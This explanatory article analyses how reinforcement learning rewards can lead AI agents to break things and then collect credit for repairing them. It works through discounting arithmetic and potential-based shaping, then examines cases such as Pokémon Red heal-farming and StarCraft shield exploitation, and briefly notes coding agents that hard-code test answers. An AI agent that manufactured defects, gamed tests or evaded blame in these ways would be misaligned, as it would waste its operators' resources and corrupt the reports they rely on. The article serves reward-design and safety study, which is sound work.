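# When reinforcement learning rewards agents for creating the problems they then solve

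## What does it mean for an AI agent to create the problems it solves?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring system returns a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers use it to train AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, including agents that write and repair other programs. If an agent gets more reward when there is more to repair, it may learn to break things and then repair them.

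Suppose a company is training a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run tests, and asks it to add an export function to some billing software. At turn 3, the agent changes a date routine that the export function doesn't need, and a test that had been passing starts to fail. At turn 7, the agent notices the failing test and fixes the routine. The company's scoring system counts every test that goes from failing to passing, so it credits the agent with one fix. If the agent had left the date routine alone, the finished software would be the same, but the count would be zero. Nobody could tell from the log of this one run whether the agent made a one-time mistake at turn 3 or does this habitually.

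### The basic vocabulary

The standard textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The coding agent's environment is a set of files and a command line. An agent's policy is the rule it learns in training for choosing actions. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible next actions given everything that has happened so far.

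*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a paper on training such agents, describes a typical setup. In each turn, the agent acts, for example by submitting a block of code, and the environment returns an observation, such as the code's output. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, which ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches the turn limit. Tests then check the state of the environment, regardless of how the agent reached it, and give a reward of 1 or 0. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result. The billing company used a process reward, which rewards intermediate steps, such as each test that starts to pass.

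The return is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards usually discounted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives seven steps after the start adds 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, to the return. Training looks for a policy whose expected return is high, meaning the average over all the episodes the policy might produce.

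The training system normally resets the environment after each episode, so a bug left behind in one attempt is gone by the next. Episodes often sit inside an outer loop, which is any process that selects or retrains policies using the results of many earlier episodes or deployments. For example, a company runs an outer loop when it collects its agent's successful repairs and trains the next version on them.

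### Reward hacking

Designers can seldom express everything they want as a number, so, as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* puts it, they end up using "imperfect but easily measured proxies". For language models, the proxy usually comes from a scoring model trained on human preferences, another AI model acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a suite of tests, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Each captures only part of what people care about. Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

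Skalse and colleagues defined this idea formally. A pair of reward functions, one for what the designer wants and one for what the training system measures, is hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose the billing company values the finished export function at 10 points and loses one point for every turn the agent spends. A clean run of five turns is worth 5 to the company, and a run of eight turns with a break and a repair is worth 2. The training system counts fixes, so it scores the clean run 0 and the other run 1. This reverses the company's ranking, so the pair is hackable. If the company cared only about the final state of the program, the two runs would tie, and these two policies alone would not make the pair hackable. The detour is a loss only because it wastes turns or leaves the software broken for hours.

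The same paper proves that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, any pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for that reason. Still, a designer cannot expect a proxy to be both informative and safe against every hack, and has to ask which hacks a given reward encourages.

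Coding agents already hack their rewards often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that hard-code the answers to the tests that check their work, or exploit the tests. Breaking a routine and then repairing it is a different sort of hack, because the grader's record is accurate. The test failed, the agent repaired the routine, and the test now passes, so making the tests harder to cheat would not help the billing company.

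### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, contains the best-known early statement of the problem. It illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for cleaning messes up, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". This was a thought experiment, and the paper reports no trial in which a machine behaved that way, so the example shows only that researchers had foreseen the problem by 2016.

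Russell and Norvig (1995) had seen this problem two decades earlier. In a footnote to *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, they warned that if success means the amount of dirt cleaned up, a clever floor-cleaning agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition, the agent cleans up the dirt, dumps it all back on the floor and cleans it up again. There they also propose a better measure, one point for each clean square at each time step.

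The two measures give very different results even in the textbook's toy world of two squares and 1,000 time steps. Suppose both squares start dirty and the agent can dump dirt as well as suck it up. With one point per square cleaned, an agent that cleans both squares and stops earns 2 points, while one that keeps dumping and sucking up dirt on one square earns about 500. With one point per clean square per step, the same agents earn nearly 2,000 and about 1,500 respectively, because the dumping agent leaves one square dirty half the time.

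### What counts as a manufactured defect

A manufactured defect is a repairable fault that an agent causes and then earns reward for repairing. The agent causes a fault if the fault would not exist had the agent acted otherwise. The fault must be repairable because an agent cannot earn reward for repairing irreversible damage. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database has therefore not manufactured a defect, though it has done far more harm than the billing agent. The reward can come from any source that credits the repair, such as a count of tests, a grateful user's rating or the selection of training examples in an outer loop.

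Some researchers break code on purpose to train agents on the repairs. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the training system injects a bug into a codebase, and a solver agent earns reward if all the tests pass after its patch. A failed patch can become part of a new, harder bug. The designers asked for these bugs and confined them to practice material, so no one is gaming the reward, and the method doesn't raise the same worry as damage that nobody asked for.

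Four other behaviours are easy to confuse with it.

When models fix a bug, they sometimes also rewrite code that was not broken. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short Python programs, so that they knew the smallest possible repair for each, and measured how much more than that a model changed. In one example, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both repairs passed the same five tests. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale where 1 would be a complete rewrite. This suggests that much of the excess comes from how models interpret the task. The unnecessary changes waste a reviewer's time, but the model did not create the problem it solved, because the researchers had planted the bug, and the extra lines earned no extra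 credit from the tests. A model would be creating its own problem if its rewriting broke something new and it then earned credit for fixing it.

Another is reporting a fault that does not exist. The developers of curl, a widely used open-source tool, paid outsiders for reports of security flaws until the end of January 2026. They stopped because they were flooded with fake and AI-generated reports, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The people who sent those reports invented flaws without damaging curl, and a developer who tries to reproduce an invented flaw will eventually find that it does not exist. A manufactured defect survives that check because the fault is real.

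The hardest cases to classify are natural faults that an agent allows to persist or return. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track, learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. By OpenAI's account, its scores were on average 20 percent higher than those of human players. The agent exploited the supply of targets but did not create it. A maintenance agent that restarts a leaking server every night, and earns credit for a fix each time, would be doing something similar if the leak was there before it arrived. The server's owner may see little difference between this and sabotage, and the incentive is much the same. The remedies still differ, because tracing who introduced the leak would clear the agent entirely. If the agent's own patch makes the server leak again, the agent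 has caused the fault and the definition applies.

Agents also create problems through carelessness, which is extremely common. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Of the 610 runs that succeeded, 71% had recovered from at least one error. The paper counts any problematic step as an error, such as acting on a wrong assumption, so not every error involved broken code. The models date from 2025, so today's rates may be different. These errors are merely careless because the benchmark gives credit only for the final state, so recovering from them earned nothing in itself. If a scoring system rewards the recovery separately, the same errors meet all three conditions.

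So a single log will rarely show whether an agent is careless or has learned to create defects. Comparing how often things break under different reward schemes is more informative, because a careless agent breaks things about as often whether or not repairs are rewarded, while an agent that has learned to create defects breaks more when they are.

### Why no intent is needed

An agent can learn this behaviour without anything like a plan, although Amodei and colleagues used the word "intentionally" to describe what their robot did. Suppose the billing company runs its task 100 times, and in five of those runs the agent accidentally breaks the date routine and then repairs it. Each of those five runs scores one more fix than the rest. The training algorithm compares returns and raises the probability of the actions in the better-scoring runs, including the stray edit at turn 3 that broke the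 routine. That edit then appears slightly more often in the next batch, and the process repeats.

Many irrelevant actions get the same boost in any one batch, but most of these boosts cancel out over many batches because the actions occur as often in low-scoring runs as in high-scoring ones. The boost to the breakage persists because every rewarded fix of this kind follows a breakage. Training reinforces whatever reliably precedes reward, and nothing in the algorithm identifies one step of a rewarded sequence as a mistake. Amodei and colleagues wrote of a related hack that, from the agent's point of view, it is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

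*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) documents a case in which training strengthened a harmless habit that no one wanted. OpenAI traced its models' growing use of metaphors about goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers mentioning the creatures above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit then appeared in answers given without that personality, and OpenAI found many of the creature words in model-written text that it had reused to train a later model. This is an example of an outer loop, and it shows that a reward can build up a behaviour its designers never intended and carry it into the next generation of models. It is not evidence that any model has learned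 to damage code.

An agent may also create problems intentionally. Rogero cites models whose written reasoning discusses how to cheat a test. But searching that reasoning for signs of intent would miss a policy that had learned to break things without intending to, because breakage came before reward.

### Why compare agents with mechanics and doctors?

Mechanics and doctors often both diagnose a problem and sell the treatment, so they too can gain from work the customer did not need. Economists have studied how payment rules affect such experts' behavior for half a century, and designers of AI rewards can draw on their theory and field evidence. Many of these services are credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether the service was needed. The billing company is in much the same position if it receives only working software and a report that one bug was fixed.

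## When does a reward function pay for breaking something and then repairing it?

The billing company's count of fixes doesn't go down when a passing test starts to fail, so an agent loses no points when it breaks the date routine and gains one when it repairs the routine. Whether this raises the agent's total reward depends on how much reward it gives up by doing so.

### The break-and-repair cycle

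Suppose the agent has only two options. It can finish the export function, which earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or it can spend two steps breaking the date routine and then repairing it. Each repair earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99.

An agent that finishes immediately has a return of 10. An agent that breaks and repairs the routine forever gets nothing at step 0, 1 at step 1, nothing at step 2, 1 at step 3 and so on, so its return is

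0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The best policy under this reward never delivers the export function.

A turn limit, which real episodes usually have, doesn't remove the incentive. If the agent has 100 turns, its best policy is to run the cycle 49 times and finish the job on turn 99, for a return of about 35. The company gets working software, and testing the final result reveals nothing wrong.

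A large enough reward for finishing removes the incentive to repeat the cycle. Each cycle adds 0.99 but delays the final reward by two steps, which reduces its value by about 2 percent. When the final reward is 10, that reduction is only 0.2, so the agent gains by cycling. Once the final reward is above about 50, the agent does better to finish. Heavier discounting also works. With a discount factor of 0.9, the endless cycle is worth less than 5, and the agent does best to finish immediately, but it also neglects all other delayed rewards.

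Penalizing damage is more direct. Suppose the company also subtracts 1 whenever a passing test starts to fail. One cycle then brings −1, followed by +1 discounted to 0.99, for a net loss of 0.01. Repeating the cycle forever loses about 0.5, so the agent should finish the job instead. The penalty must be nearly as large as the bonus. If the company subtracted only 0.5 per new defect, each cycle would still earn a net 0.49, and repeating it forever would earn about 25, well above the 10 for finishing.

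### Potential-based shaping

An agent that gets no reward until the end of a long task learns slowly, so engineers often add rewards for intermediate progress. They call this reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which measures how good the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

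F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F to a reward function leaves its optimal policies, the ones with the highest expected return, unchanged. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as long as the agent can control which of the remaining ones happens.

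The potential doesn't have to be accurate to leave the best policies unchanged. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses a language model's estimate of progress as the potential, and that estimate can be wrong at any state. In the paper's three-state test problem, the best policy stayed the same with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the task reward.

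For the billing company, a natural potential is minus the number of open defects. It is 0 when the date routine works and −1 when it is broken. Breaking the routine adds 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99 to the reward. Repairing it adds 0.99 × 0 − (−1) = +1, discounted to 0.99 because it comes one step later. The two cancel exactly, however often the agent repeats the cycle, and finishing the job is again the best thing to do.

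| Rule | Breaking | Repairing | One cycle, discounted | Endless cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per repair | 0 | +1 | +0.99 | about +50 |
| +1 per repair, −1 per new defect | −1 | +1 | −0.01 | about −0.5 |
| Potential-based shaping | −0.99 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule that adds and subtracts 1 is almost potential-based. It gives the same rewards as the potential-based rule, minus 0.01 for every step that ends with a defect open. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, but the difference acts as a small penalty on open defects, so it discourages sabotage.

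Ng and colleagues had older failures in mind, such as a simulated bicycle that rode in circles because its designers rewarded progress toward a goal and did not penalize moving away from it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives a simple example without discounting. Every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then yields +2 and a step back −1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 per round trip and can eventually collect more reward than any trip to the goal would give it. The potential-based version also subtracts 3 for a step back, so a round trip yields −2, the same as without the bonus.

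### Why the rewards cancel

The proof rests on a sum in which neighboring terms cancel. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so do the γ²Φ(s₂) terms, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps, the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because the starting state comes before its first action. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, the other term goes to zero as T grows. Every policy then gets the same total from shaping, so shaping can't change which policy is best.

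Jenner and colleagues compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. A hiker who climbs a hill and returns to the same spot has gained no height, whatever the route.

Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps in a cycle can still earn positive shaping rewards, even though the discounted sum over the whole cycle is zero. In the billing example, the repair still earns +1, and each idle step while the routine is broken earns 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = +0.01. These small rewards exactly offset the extra discounting of a delayed repair reward, so breaking the routine, waiting any number of steps and then repairing it still nets zero.

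The cancellation fails if a designer rewards only increases in the potential Φ. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) analyze a "naive" bonus of max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) for an agent crossing a small grid. The agent gains reward for moving closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Rewarding an agent for each repair follows the same rule, with the potential equal to minus the number of open defects. They prove that over any closed loop where the potential changes, the bonus adds up to half the total absolute change in potential, so it is always positive.

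Their example is an agent that moves back and forth between two neighboring cells. Each round takes six actions, two to move and four to turn around twice. A round earns about 0.118, so repeating it forever gives a return of 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. In their experiments, none of the 20 agents trained with the naive bonus learned the task.

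Giving each bonus only once would stop the endless loop. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied reward functions written by language models, which often contain milestone bonuses. They note that an agent can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but that the bonus can still change which course of action the agent prefers. If the billing software had 200 passing tests and the company rewarded the repair of each test only once, the agent could still collect 200 bonuses by breaking and repairing every test.

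### What happens when the episode ends

Most tasks do end, and then the last potential, γᵀΦ(s_T), doesn't shrink to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping adds the potential of each new state and subtracts it on the next step. The final state has no next step, so any potential it has stays in the return. The standard solution is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

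Suppose the billing software has 12 old defects in a module that the agent may not edit, so the potential is −12 at every step before the job ends. If the final state also had a potential of −12, finishing immediately would give the agent 10 for the job plus 0.12 from shaping. Doing nothing forever would give it 0.12 at every step, or 12 in total after discounting, so the agent would do better by never finishing. If the final potential is zero instead, finishing immediately gives 10 plus 12, which is 10 more than stalling, the same gap as without shaping. In the three-state test by Hounwanou and colleagues, the final state had a positive potential in some cases, which did no harm because it favored finishing.

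Müller and Kudenko apply the same rule when a time limit cuts off an episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the ordinary potential at their limit of 324 steps, where the leftover is at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4 percent, of the largest potential. That is small enough to ignore in their setting, but after 20 turns the leftover could be as much as about 82 percent.

If the final potential is set to zero, an agent that breaks the date routine and ends the episode without repairing it receives +1, because the potential goes from −1 to 0. This cancels the earlier penalty, so shaping neither rewards nor punishes leaving the routine broken. The task reward has to discourage that, for example by giving the 10 only if all the tests pass at the end.

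### What the theorem does not promise

Shaping also preserves any flaw in the reward it is added to. If the company keeps the reward of 1 per repair and adds potential-based shaping to it, the endless cycle is still optimal and worth about 50, so the shaping has to replace the repair bonus.

The theorem also concerns the best policy, which training may not find. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep a running estimate of the return from each action, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial estimates. This can speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good those estimates are. Even using the true value of each state as the potential can fail. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 by 25 grid. When the initial estimates were 0, the agent quickly learned to reach the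 goal, but when they were 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that shaping can also make agents behave worse during training. In one of their tasks, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. Because terminal states have a potential of zero, stepping into the lava halfway along the route brought an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal brought about 0.12. Later rewards make up for this difference in the full return, so lava is never the best choice, but agents early in training hadn't learned that yet. For agents with the wider of two fields of view, 53 percent of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava when the potential was based on straight-line distance, compared with 23 percent without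 shaping. An agent repairing software has a similar short-term incentive if it can end the episode while a defect is open.

The potential that measured the shortest walkable path did much better on the lava task. But on a simpler task, 3 of 10 agents with the narrower view got stuck in loops under that potential and never learned, while all 10 agents without shaping learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small rewards for standing still caused this. They changed the potential to penalize standing still, but 2 of 10 agents failed anyway, so the cause remains unknown.

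Those small rewards matter more if the training algorithm adds up rewards without discounting. Breaking the routine then gives −0.99 and repairing it gives +1, for a net reward of 0.01. Leaving it broken for 100 steps before repairing it raises the net reward to about 1. The shaping formula and the training algorithm therefore need to use the same discount factor.

### A general condition

The billing example is unusually simple, because the repair follows immediately and the company either always charges for damage or never does. In general, an agent gains by causing a defect when

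γᵈb > c + qP

Here b is the bonus for the repair, d is the number of steps between causing the defect and collecting the bonus, c is the reward lost to the extra work, q is the chance that the agent is blamed, and P is the penalty if it is. All amounts are valued at the moment the agent causes the defect. The inequality compares two policies that are identical except that one causes and repairs the defect. It shows which policy the reward favors, but the agent must still try causing and repairing the defect during training before that behavior can be reinforced.

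When the company pays 1 per repair and never charges for damage, b is 1, d is 1 and q is 0. The only loss comes from delaying the final reward of 10, which reduces its value by about 0.2. The left side is 0.99, which is larger than this loss, so the agent earns more by causing the defect and repairing it.

**The bonus, b,** includes everything the agent earns because the repair took place. Reducing it weakens the motive for sabotage, but also the motive to repair defects that were already there. If repairs sometimes fail, the expected bonus is b times the chance of success. That chance is probably higher for a defect the agent made itself, because its record of edits shows what to undo.

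**The delay, d,** lowers the value of the repair bonus through the discount factor. At 0.99 per step, a bonus that arrives after 100 steps is worth only 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Delaying the bonus therefore discourages the agent from breaking something to repair it, but also makes repairing damage it didn't cause less attractive by the same proportion.

**The reward given up, c,** accounts for the turns the agent uses to break and repair something, any penalty per turn, and whatever it could have earned in the meantime. It is low when breaking something takes one edit and repairing it means reversing that edit. A large reward for finishing the task raises c, because the extra work delays that reward.

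**The chance of blame, q,** depends on whether anyone can tell that the agent caused the defect. The billing company doesn't check this in its count, so q is 0. If it subtracted a penalty of 1 each time it traced a defect to the agent, the detour would stop being worthwhile once q rose above about 0.8, or four in five defects traced. Potential-based shaping avoids the tracing problem within an episode by subtracting reward for every drop in the potential, whatever the cause. This exactly offsets the discounted bonus, so the agent is left with only the cost of the work.

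**The penalty, P,** can partly make up for poor detection. If the company raised it from 1 to 5, catching about one defect in six would be enough. In theory, a large penalty applied rarely deters as well as a small one applied often, because training optimizes the average return, but an agent that is rarely caught during training has few examples to learn from. A large penalty also makes mistaken blame more harmful, because an agent that is sometimes penalized for defects it didn't cause may learn to avoid all fragile code, even code that needs repair.

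## Have trained agents done this in games and simple tasks?

At least one group of researchers has trained agents that got themselves hurt in the video game Pokémon Red and then collected reward for healing. In most of the other cases people cite, the agents exploited problems that the game itself kept restoring, or repeatedly collected a bonus unrelated to damage.

### Healing in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, the player explores a map with a party of up to six creatures and fights others. Each creature loses hit points (HP) when it gets hurt. If the whole party runs out of HP, the player blacks out and restarts at the last Pokémon Center (a healing station) they visited, or at home if they haven't visited one. In *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game, up to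 and including a set of quests in Cerulean City.

Even this part of the game takes skilled human players about 17,000 button presses, so the researchers added rewards for progress along the way. An agent earned 2 for each completed event, such as beating a trainer, 0.005 for each new map position, and a further reward for raising its party's levels. It also earned a reward for healing:

R_heal = 2.5 × Σ (HP after − HP before) / maximum HP

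The sum runs over the party, and the reward applies only when HP is gained. If a creature falls to half health and a potion restores it fully, the agent earns 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, as much as it earns for exploring 250 new positions. Losing health carries no penalty, so the agent can earn another 1.25 by letting the creature fall to half health and healing it again. This is the one-sided bonus that Khabibullaev and Dandekar analyzed, with the party's health as the potential.

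Most agents started with a creature called Squirtle, but the researchers also trained some that started with Charmander or Bulbasaur. The Bulbasaur agents found the loophole in a cave called Mt. Moon, where they learned to fight wild Zubats. A Zubat has a move that drains its opponent's health to restore its own, and Bulbasaur has a move that drains the health back. Bulbasaur's health kept falling and rising in a nearly endless battle, and the agent earned reward for each rise. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Pokémon Center and collected the reward for healing there too.

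These agents averaged 399 heals and 88 visits to Pokémon Centers per episode. Skilled human players averaged 23 heals while completing the whole segment. None of the Bulbasaur agents reached Cerulean City, on the far side of Mt. Moon. When Pleines and colleagues trained Bulbasaur agents without the heal reward, they averaged about 9 heals and reached the city in 26 percent of episodes.

The agents without the heal reward had longer episodes, because they completed more events and each completed event adds 2,048 steps. Using the average number of events to estimate episode length, we get about one heal every 180 steps with the reward and one every 10,000 without it.

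This comes close to a manufactured defect, because the agent earned reward for restoring health it had lost. It is less clear that the agent caused the loss, since the Zubat did the damage, but the agent could have avoided much of it by trying to run from the wild creature or by winning the fight quickly. The long battles also earned little other reward. A party gains experience only when it defeats an opponent, so prolonging a fight adds nothing to the level reward, and it uncovers no new map positions.

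The with-and-without comparison is also the right way to tell a learned habit from carelessness. Its main weakness is that the researchers counted heals but not injuries. Leveling up also restores some HP, but the agents could hardly have healed hundreds of times without taking a lot of damage. More importantly, getting hurt is a normal part of this game. The agents learned to prolong a kind of damage that every player suffers, which is a smaller step than learning to break something that was working.

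### Why some agents found the loophole and others did not

All the agents had the same heal reward, yet the standard Squirtle agent averaged only 13 heals. Pleines and colleagues also saw a similar exploit in agents that started with Charmander, agents with a memory network, and agents that chose their own first creature. In at least one of the five training runs for each of these set-ups, the agent fought wild creatures near its home town and went back to the player's mother, who heals the party. Agents in these set-ups beat the first major opponent, Brock, in 69 to 79 percent of episodes, compared with 99 percent for the standard Squirtle agent.

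An agent won't necessarily learn to cause damage, even when it is rewarded for a cycle of damage and repair. It has to come across the cycle during training, and Bulbasaur's healing move made the cycle easy to find. Discounting probably helped keep the agents in the cycle. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 5 percent of its full value, so an agent lost little by ignoring distant goals.

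Removing the heal reward stopped the farming but created another problem, as the results for five set-ups show. In each cell, the first figure is with the heal reward and the second is without it. Misty is the main opponent in Cerulean City.

| Agent | Heals per episode | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 12.8 / 1.5 | 85% / 91% | 27% / 7% |
| Squirtle, faster game settings | 48.0 / 2.7 | 93% / 73% | 33% / 12% |
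| Chooses its own starter | 33.8 / 5.8 | 75% / 45% | 29% / 1% |
| Charmander | 25.9 / 2.7 | 53% / 88% | 2% / 0% |
| Bulbasaur | 399.3 / 8.7 | 0% / 26% | 0% / 0% |

Pleines and colleagues conclude that removing the reward generally made agents worse, except with Bulbasaur. Without it, the agents almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers. The standard Squirtle agent's visits fell from 19 per episode to 0.04. It still blacked out nine or ten times per episode, but now it restarted at home each time and had to walk back.

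The results in the table only partly support that conclusion. The Charmander agents also got further without the reward, at least as far as Cerulean City, and the standard Squirtle agents reached the city slightly more often. The clearest losses came later, against Misty. Each set-up had five training runs, and results differed widely between runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

The heal reward therefore helped in some set-ups but encouraged sabotage in others. Pleines and colleagues recommend rethinking it, but they do not report testing a version that also penalizes lost health. Such a penalty would have removed the net reward from the Zubat battles and might have kept some incentive to visit a Pokémon Center.

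### Agents that profit from their own setbacks

*ELLA* (2021) recounts an older case with the same structure, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles. The agent didn't break anything in the ordinary sense, but on each lap it created some of the distance that it then earned reward for closing.

*Trial without Error* (2017) describes agents that learned to die in the game Road Runner, where a bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote that chases it. Dying at a precise moment on Level 1 makes the game repeat part of that level. The agents score more by replaying it than by moving on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

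The agent causes this setback too, but the case fits the definition less closely because the game gives no points for recovering from a death. Instead, dying returns the agent to a place where it can easily earn points from birdseed and the coyote. A coding agent would be doing the equivalent if it crashed a job on purpose because the restarted job begins with an easy, well-rewarded section.

The researchers trained a separate network, the Blocker, to recognize and stop fatal actions. They warn that an agent exploring at random may find a way of dying that looks unlike the Blocker's training examples, and so learn a new version of the exploit. A filter that recognizes only familiar kinds of damage still lets the agent earn reward for unfamiliar kinds.

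### Problems that come back on their own

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, many written for the collection by the researchers involved. One comes from Mikayel Samvelyan, a designer of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. This benchmark stages small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. The agents earned reward for every point of health or shield they took from the enemy.

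Some enemy units belong to a race called the Protoss, whose shields recharge. Samvelyan reports that the agents passed up chances to destroy these units. Instead, they would repeatedly "allow these units to recover their shields, then inflict damage again".

The gain from this can be large. One Protoss unit, the stalker, has 80 hit points and 80 shield points, according to *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022). Destroying it straight away removes 160 points. If the agents let the shield recharge fully once before destroying it, they can remove 240, or 50 percent more.

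The agents also had to hold back from attacking for some time. *JaxMARL* (2023), which includes a simplified version of these battles, notes that shields recharge only after 10 seconds out of combat and are unlikely to do so within one short fight. The cycle is therefore harder to explain as a side effect of slow or clumsy attacks. Samvelyan's account gives no figures for how often the agents did this or how much reward it brought them.

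Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit. The patch may have been incomplete, because *SMAClite* (2023) warns that regeneration can push a benchmark's total reward above its intended maximum of 20 per battle.

The boat-racing agent in the game CoastRunners also exploited a renewable supply of targets. It circled in a lagoon, timing its laps to hit each of three targets just as it reappeared, even though the boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats. Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different target layout would probably have prevented this, so the reward function alone would not have been enough to predict it.

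Both games restore the shields or targets for any player, so neither agent created a new problem. The StarCraft agents come closer to the definition because they could have ended the problem but chose actions that prolonged it. A maintenance agent would do the same if it could permanently fix a leaking server but only restarted it. Rewarding that agent for the number of hours without a leak would discourage it from relying on restarts.

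### Behavior that only looks like sabotage

An agent can also undo and redo its own work even when the reward discourages undoing it. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues trained agents on a small grid, where one task was to combine wood and metal into an axe. Completing the task earned a reward of 100. In one version, the agent also earned 1 for first picking up a material and lost 100 for dropping it. In one example episode, the trained agent picked up the metal, then repeatedly dropped it and picked it up again until its 100 steps ran out.

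Only the first pick-up earned any reward, and under the stated rules each drop lost the agent a lot of it, although on video the agent seems to be farming a pick-up bonus. Co-Reyes and colleagues blame the added rewards for biasing the agent. They may be right, but a loop that loses reward is better evidence of failed learning than of reward farming. A loop in an agent's log is a reason to check which actions earn reward, but it isn't enough to establish that the agent learned the loop because it earned reward.

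*Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?* (Smaldino, 2018) describes a simulated robot, from a project written in 2009, whose reward seemed likely to encourage it to seek trouble. The robot moved in a white arena of about 100 by 126 centimeters, with a black border it could not cross. It earned 1 point for every 10 centimeters it traveled forward, plus a bonus for turning away when the border blocked its path. The bonus was 2 points for a left or right turn that cleared the path, but only 1 for turning back the way it came, because Smaldino wanted to keep the robot from simply going back and forth.

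Smaldino does not report that the robot sought out the border in order to turn away from it. The robot would have gained little by doing so, because repeatedly turning away from the border and then back toward it would earn 2 points every two moves, while crossing the arena and turning around would earn about 10.

The robot did start turning more often late in its training. It replaced an about-face with a left turn in one situation, which broke up its long straight runs, and its total reward fell. Smaldino attributes this to the learning method, which chose the action with the highest immediate reward. A left turn earned 2 points instead of 1, and the method did not account for the shorter runs that followed. The same limitation would have made it difficult for the robot to learn a detour that lowers its reward at first but raises it later. The experiment was a single training run of 502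 moves, so it is weak evidence of what a more capable learner would do with a bigger bonus for turning.

### Rewarding the steps of a code repair

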